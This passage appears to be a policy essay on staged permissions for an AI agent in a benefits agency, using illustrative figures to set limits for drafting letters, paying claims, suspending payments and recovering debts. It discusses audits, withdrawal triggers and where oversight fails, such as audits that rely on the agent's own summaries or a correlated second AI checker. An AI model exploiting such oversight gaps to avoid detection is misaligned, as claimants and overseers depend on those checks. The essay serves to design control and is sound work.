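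Only 12 of those 45 drugs had conditional authorisations, so the study mostly covers obligations attached to other approvals. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* reports a median delay of 6 months for conditional European approvals and 29 months for regular ones. Yearly renewal may have pressured companies, though the number of drugs was small. In the whole European group, half of the approvals had unfinished obligations in December 2018, all of them behind schedule.

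Evidence can take years to arrive even when it is on time. Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) examined 26 cancer medicines in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*. By March 2025, 14 still had conditional status, 10 had moved to ordinary authorisation and 2 had left the market. One of those two left after regulators recommended against renewal, so a conditional approval can be reversed. The median time to ordinary authorisation or market exit was 4.46 years, while Spain's public health system began paying for the medicines after a median of 2.38 years.

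Rucaparib, an ovarian cancer drug, received conditional authorisation in 2018 because it shrank tumours in studies without a comparison group. Its confirmatory trial later did not show that patients lived longer on it than on chemotherapy. Regulators can change an authorisation, but that doesn't undo the treatment decisions of patients who took the drug in 2019.

An AI gate that otherwise copies this model should therefore narrow the permission automatically if the promised evidence is late, without waiting for a regulator to act.

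### An agent with four powers

Suppose a benefits agency wants one AI agent to draft letters for caseworkers to send, pay claims, suspend payments to people who no longer qualify, and recover old overpayments from benefits or wages. For each power, the table multiplies invented figures to estimate how many lasting errors a fault would cause before anyone discovered it.

| Action | Number per day | Error rate | Days to detection | Share of errors that last | Lasting errors |
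|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters | 2,000 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Pay claims | 1,000 | 1% | 7 | 10% | 7 |
| Suspend payments | 100 | 3% | 20 | 15% | 9 |
| Recover debts | 50 | 4% | 150 | 25% | 75 |

Debt recovery is the rarest action but causes 82% of the lasting errors. Its detection time is long because people may need years-old payslips to disprove a debt, as they did under Robodebt. The 7-day detection time for payments is based on auditing 50 payments a day. At a 1% error rate, a week's sample of 350 has a 97% chance of containing at least one wrong payment.

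The count weights all harms equally, so the agency also needs a ceiling for each action based on how bad the harm is. Here it accepts up to 5 lasting errors from letters or payments, 2 from suspensions and 1 from debt recovery. These ceilings are political choices that no formula can supply, and the agency should publish them.

#### How a delay and an approval change the count

If decisions take effect after a delay, fewer faulty ones take effect before the fault is found. Suppose each suspension takes effect after 14 days and staff find a fault on day 20. Staff can cancel the decisions from the last 14 days because they are still pending, and only those from the first 6 days have taken effect. This works only if people can notice the fault while decisions are pending, so the agency must notify claimants at the start of the delay. Otherwise, they will learn of the suspension only when the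 money stops.

Requiring approval from an official reduces the number of errors that go ahead. The next table is based on the assumption that officials catch 60% of errors, with a delay of 3 days for payments and 14 days for suspensions and debts.

| Action | Ceiling | Alone | With delay | With approval | With both | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letters | 5 | 0.4 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Act alone |
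| Pay claims | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | Act after a delay |
| Suspend payments | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1.1 | Act with approval, then a delay |
| Recover debts | 1 | 75 | 68 | 30 | 27 | Not act |

The agent gets the least restrictive permission that keeps the count within the ceiling. Even with both safeguards, debt cases would have to be capped at one a day, which is hardly worth automating. The agent can still collect documents for the official who decides each case.

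The result for suspensions depends more on detection time than on the quality of the approvals. If officials catch only a third of the errors, the count rises to 1.8 and stays within the ceiling. But if the errors they miss are harder to spot and take 30 days to discover instead of 20, the count rises to 2.9 and the permission fails.

### Widening and withdrawing the permission

The agency should start with fewer than 100 suspensions a day because the figures are still forecasts. It could start with 10 and require four kinds of evidence before increasing the number.

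1. **Errors.** Staff re-examine every suspension using the original documents. If they find 9 errors in 600 cases, the rate is 1.5%, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.8%, which is below the forecast of 3%.
2. **Detection.** The agency plants errors in test records and measures how many its staff find within 20 days. It also asks wrongly suspended claimants when they first noticed the problem and whom they told.
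3. **Reversal.** Staff reverse the wrong suspensions and confirm that the back pay arrived and that other databases no longer contain the mistake.
4. **Time.** The step lasts at least 60 days, three times the expected detection time, so that slower errors have a chance to appear.

At 10 a day, the 600 cases also take 60 days. The permission expires after a year. If the evidence for renewal is late for any reason, the agent returns to 10 suspensions a day.

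Planted errors also remove the agency's reason to avoid hiring auditors, because finding more of them can only improve its results.

A withdrawal trigger has to distinguish a real fault from chance variation. In a normal week, the audit of 350 payments finds 3 or 4 errors. If the trigger is set at 9 errors, chance alone sets it off in about 1% of weeks. If the true error rate rises to 4%, the audit reaches the trigger in 94% of weeks. The weekly trigger could miss smaller rises, so the agency should also check the monthly total.

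When the trigger is reached, the system freezes all the agent's pending payments and passes new claims to staff, without waiting for a committee to meet. The same should happen if the audits stop for a week, because the agency then no longer knows its detection time. A single severe event, such as an eviction after a wrong suspension, should also stop further suspensions until staff understand the cause.

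### Waiting can do permanent harm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended a precautionary principle for irreversible harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that society should sometimes pay extra to keep its options open, but that precautions can cause irreversible losses too.

The payment delay shows how serious this objection is. Each day, 990 correct payments arrive three days late. If the wait does lasting harm to one claimant in 10,000, perhaps by causing an eviction, it harms about 36 people a year. The delay prevents only 3 lasting errors per fault, so there would have to be 12 faults a year for it to prevent as much lasting harm as it causes.

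The agency can keep the safeguard and avoid most of this delay. It knows when regular payments are due, so the agent can decide on them three days earlier. The agency can pay urgent first claims immediately, up to 200 a day. At that limit, the urgent payments contribute 1.4 lasting errors and the other 800 payments contribute 3.2. The total of 4.6 is still within the ceiling.

Sunstein's critics think this kind of accounting gives too little weight to precaution. Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, argued in 2011 that a strong precautionary principle is workable if it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a serious risk, as drug licensing does. The benefits gate puts that burden on the agency, which must produce evidence before the agent can do more. But assigning the burden doesn't determine how long a claimant can safely wait for money, so the agency still has to count the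 harm from delay.

The agency should also apply the calculation to its own staff. If officials who recover debts make more lasting errors than the agent would, refusing to permit the agent does not protect anyone, and the agency may need to stop recovering those debts until it can check them properly.

### Reversible acts can add up to dependence

Years of automated drafting may not be easy to reverse, even if each draft letter is easy to correct. If a letter takes 15 minutes to write by hand, 2,000 a day require 500 hours, or about 83 people working six hours each. Once the agency has moved those people to other jobs, it will have nobody to write the letters if it switches off the agent. The lasting-error count doesn't include this loss of staff, so it stays at 0.4 throughout.

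Collingridge, who described the dilemma of control, called this kind of problem entrenchment. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, even if another option looks better on current forecasts.

The agency can apply that advice by preserving its ability to work without the agent. Staff could write 5% of letters by hand, which takes about four people. Once a year, the agency could test itself by switching off the agent for five working days. If staff can write 400 letters a day, the backlog at the end of the test is 8,000. The agency can set a maximum backlog and give the agent no new powers until a test stays within that limit.

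Collingridge's preference for small, correctable decisions resembles the incremental policymaking that the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended in 1959. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected in 1967 that a series of small decisions can drift without anyone choosing a direction, and his objection applies to Collingridge too. The agent could pass the gate for each new power while the agency gradually stops understanding its caseload. A yearly review of all the agent's powers together would help, but it wouldn't fully answer the objection, because a test of letter-writing can't show whether staff still have the judgment to handle an unusual case.

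### Some errors never surface

The 20-day detection time for suspensions covers only errors that somebody finds. Some claimants will simply give up.

The agency can compare a random audit with claimants' complaints to estimate how many wrong suspensions remain undetected. Suppose the audit finds 30 wrong suspensions, and 12 of those claimants had also complained. This suggests that complaints reveal about 40% of errors. If the agency received 40 justified complaints in total, there were probably about 100 errors. Together, the audit and complaints found 58 different errors, so about 42 remain undetected.

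If these hidden errors are scattered mistakes rather than one fault, finding some won't lead staff to the others. Counting all 42% as lasting raises the lasting share from 15% to about 51%. The count with both safeguards then rises from 1.1 to 3.7, so the agency has to reduce the cap from 100 suspensions a day to 54.

The estimate depends on the two searches being independent. If the auditors read the agent's own summaries instead of the original documents, they may find mostly the obvious errors that claimants also complain about. If 24 of the 30 errors they find match complaints, the same calculation gives a total of only 50. The agency would believe it had halved its errors when it had only made its audit worse. A second AI model that checks the agent can cause the same problem if both models misread the same documents.

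The best protection is to have people check a random sample of decisions against the original documents and, where possible, with the claimants. This would still miss someone who didn't apply because of a misleading letter, since there would be no decision to check. The agency could survey people who stopped halfway through an application, but it can't be sure of finding every such error. If an action's worst errors leave no trace, regulators should design its gate on the assumption that those errors will last.

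### Who supplies the figures

A supplier that wants a wider permission has a reason to understate irreversibility. If it claims that only 5% instead of 15% of wrong suspensions do lasting harm, the count with a 14-day delay falls from 2.7 to 0.9. The agent could then suspend payments without an official's approval.

The agency can test this claim before the agent suspends anyone, because its staff have wrongly suspended people in the past. It could contact 60 of those people and ask about debts, evictions and illness. If 15% of all wrongly suspended people suffer lasting harm, there is only about a 1.5% chance that 3 or fewer of the 60 will have suffered it. People who lost their homes may be the hardest to reach, so the agency should not count those who don't answer as unharmed.

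The gate should use the worst plausible value for any figure that nobody has tested, which is the opposite of Canada's rule for unknown answers. A cautious default gives the supplier a reason to collect evidence, though it also favours large suppliers that can afford the studies. The agency could reduce that advantage by running the survey itself and sharing the results with every bidder.

### Too few people to check

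A gate with this many measurements needs people to run it. If each check takes 10 minutes, auditing 50 payments and approving 100 suspensions takes 25 hours of work a day, or just over four people. The agency can include that cost when it decides whether the agent saves money. An outside regulator has a harder task because it may oversee hundreds of such systems.

The directive on modified organisms lets authorities agree to require less information about releasing a type of organism in a certain environment once they have enough experience with such releases. A regulator could save work by doing the same for letter-drafting agents, and concentrate on systems that suspend payments or recover debts.

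The regulator also needs a rule for when it falls behind on reviews. If permissions continue until it decides, as they do for conditional medicines, the public bears the risk of the delay. If they end, a good system shuts down because the regulator is short of staff. A better default is to limit the agent to the last scale that the evidence supported. An agency waiting to move from 10 suspensions a day to 100 would stay at 10, though it could reasonably complain if the regulator took a year to read its results.
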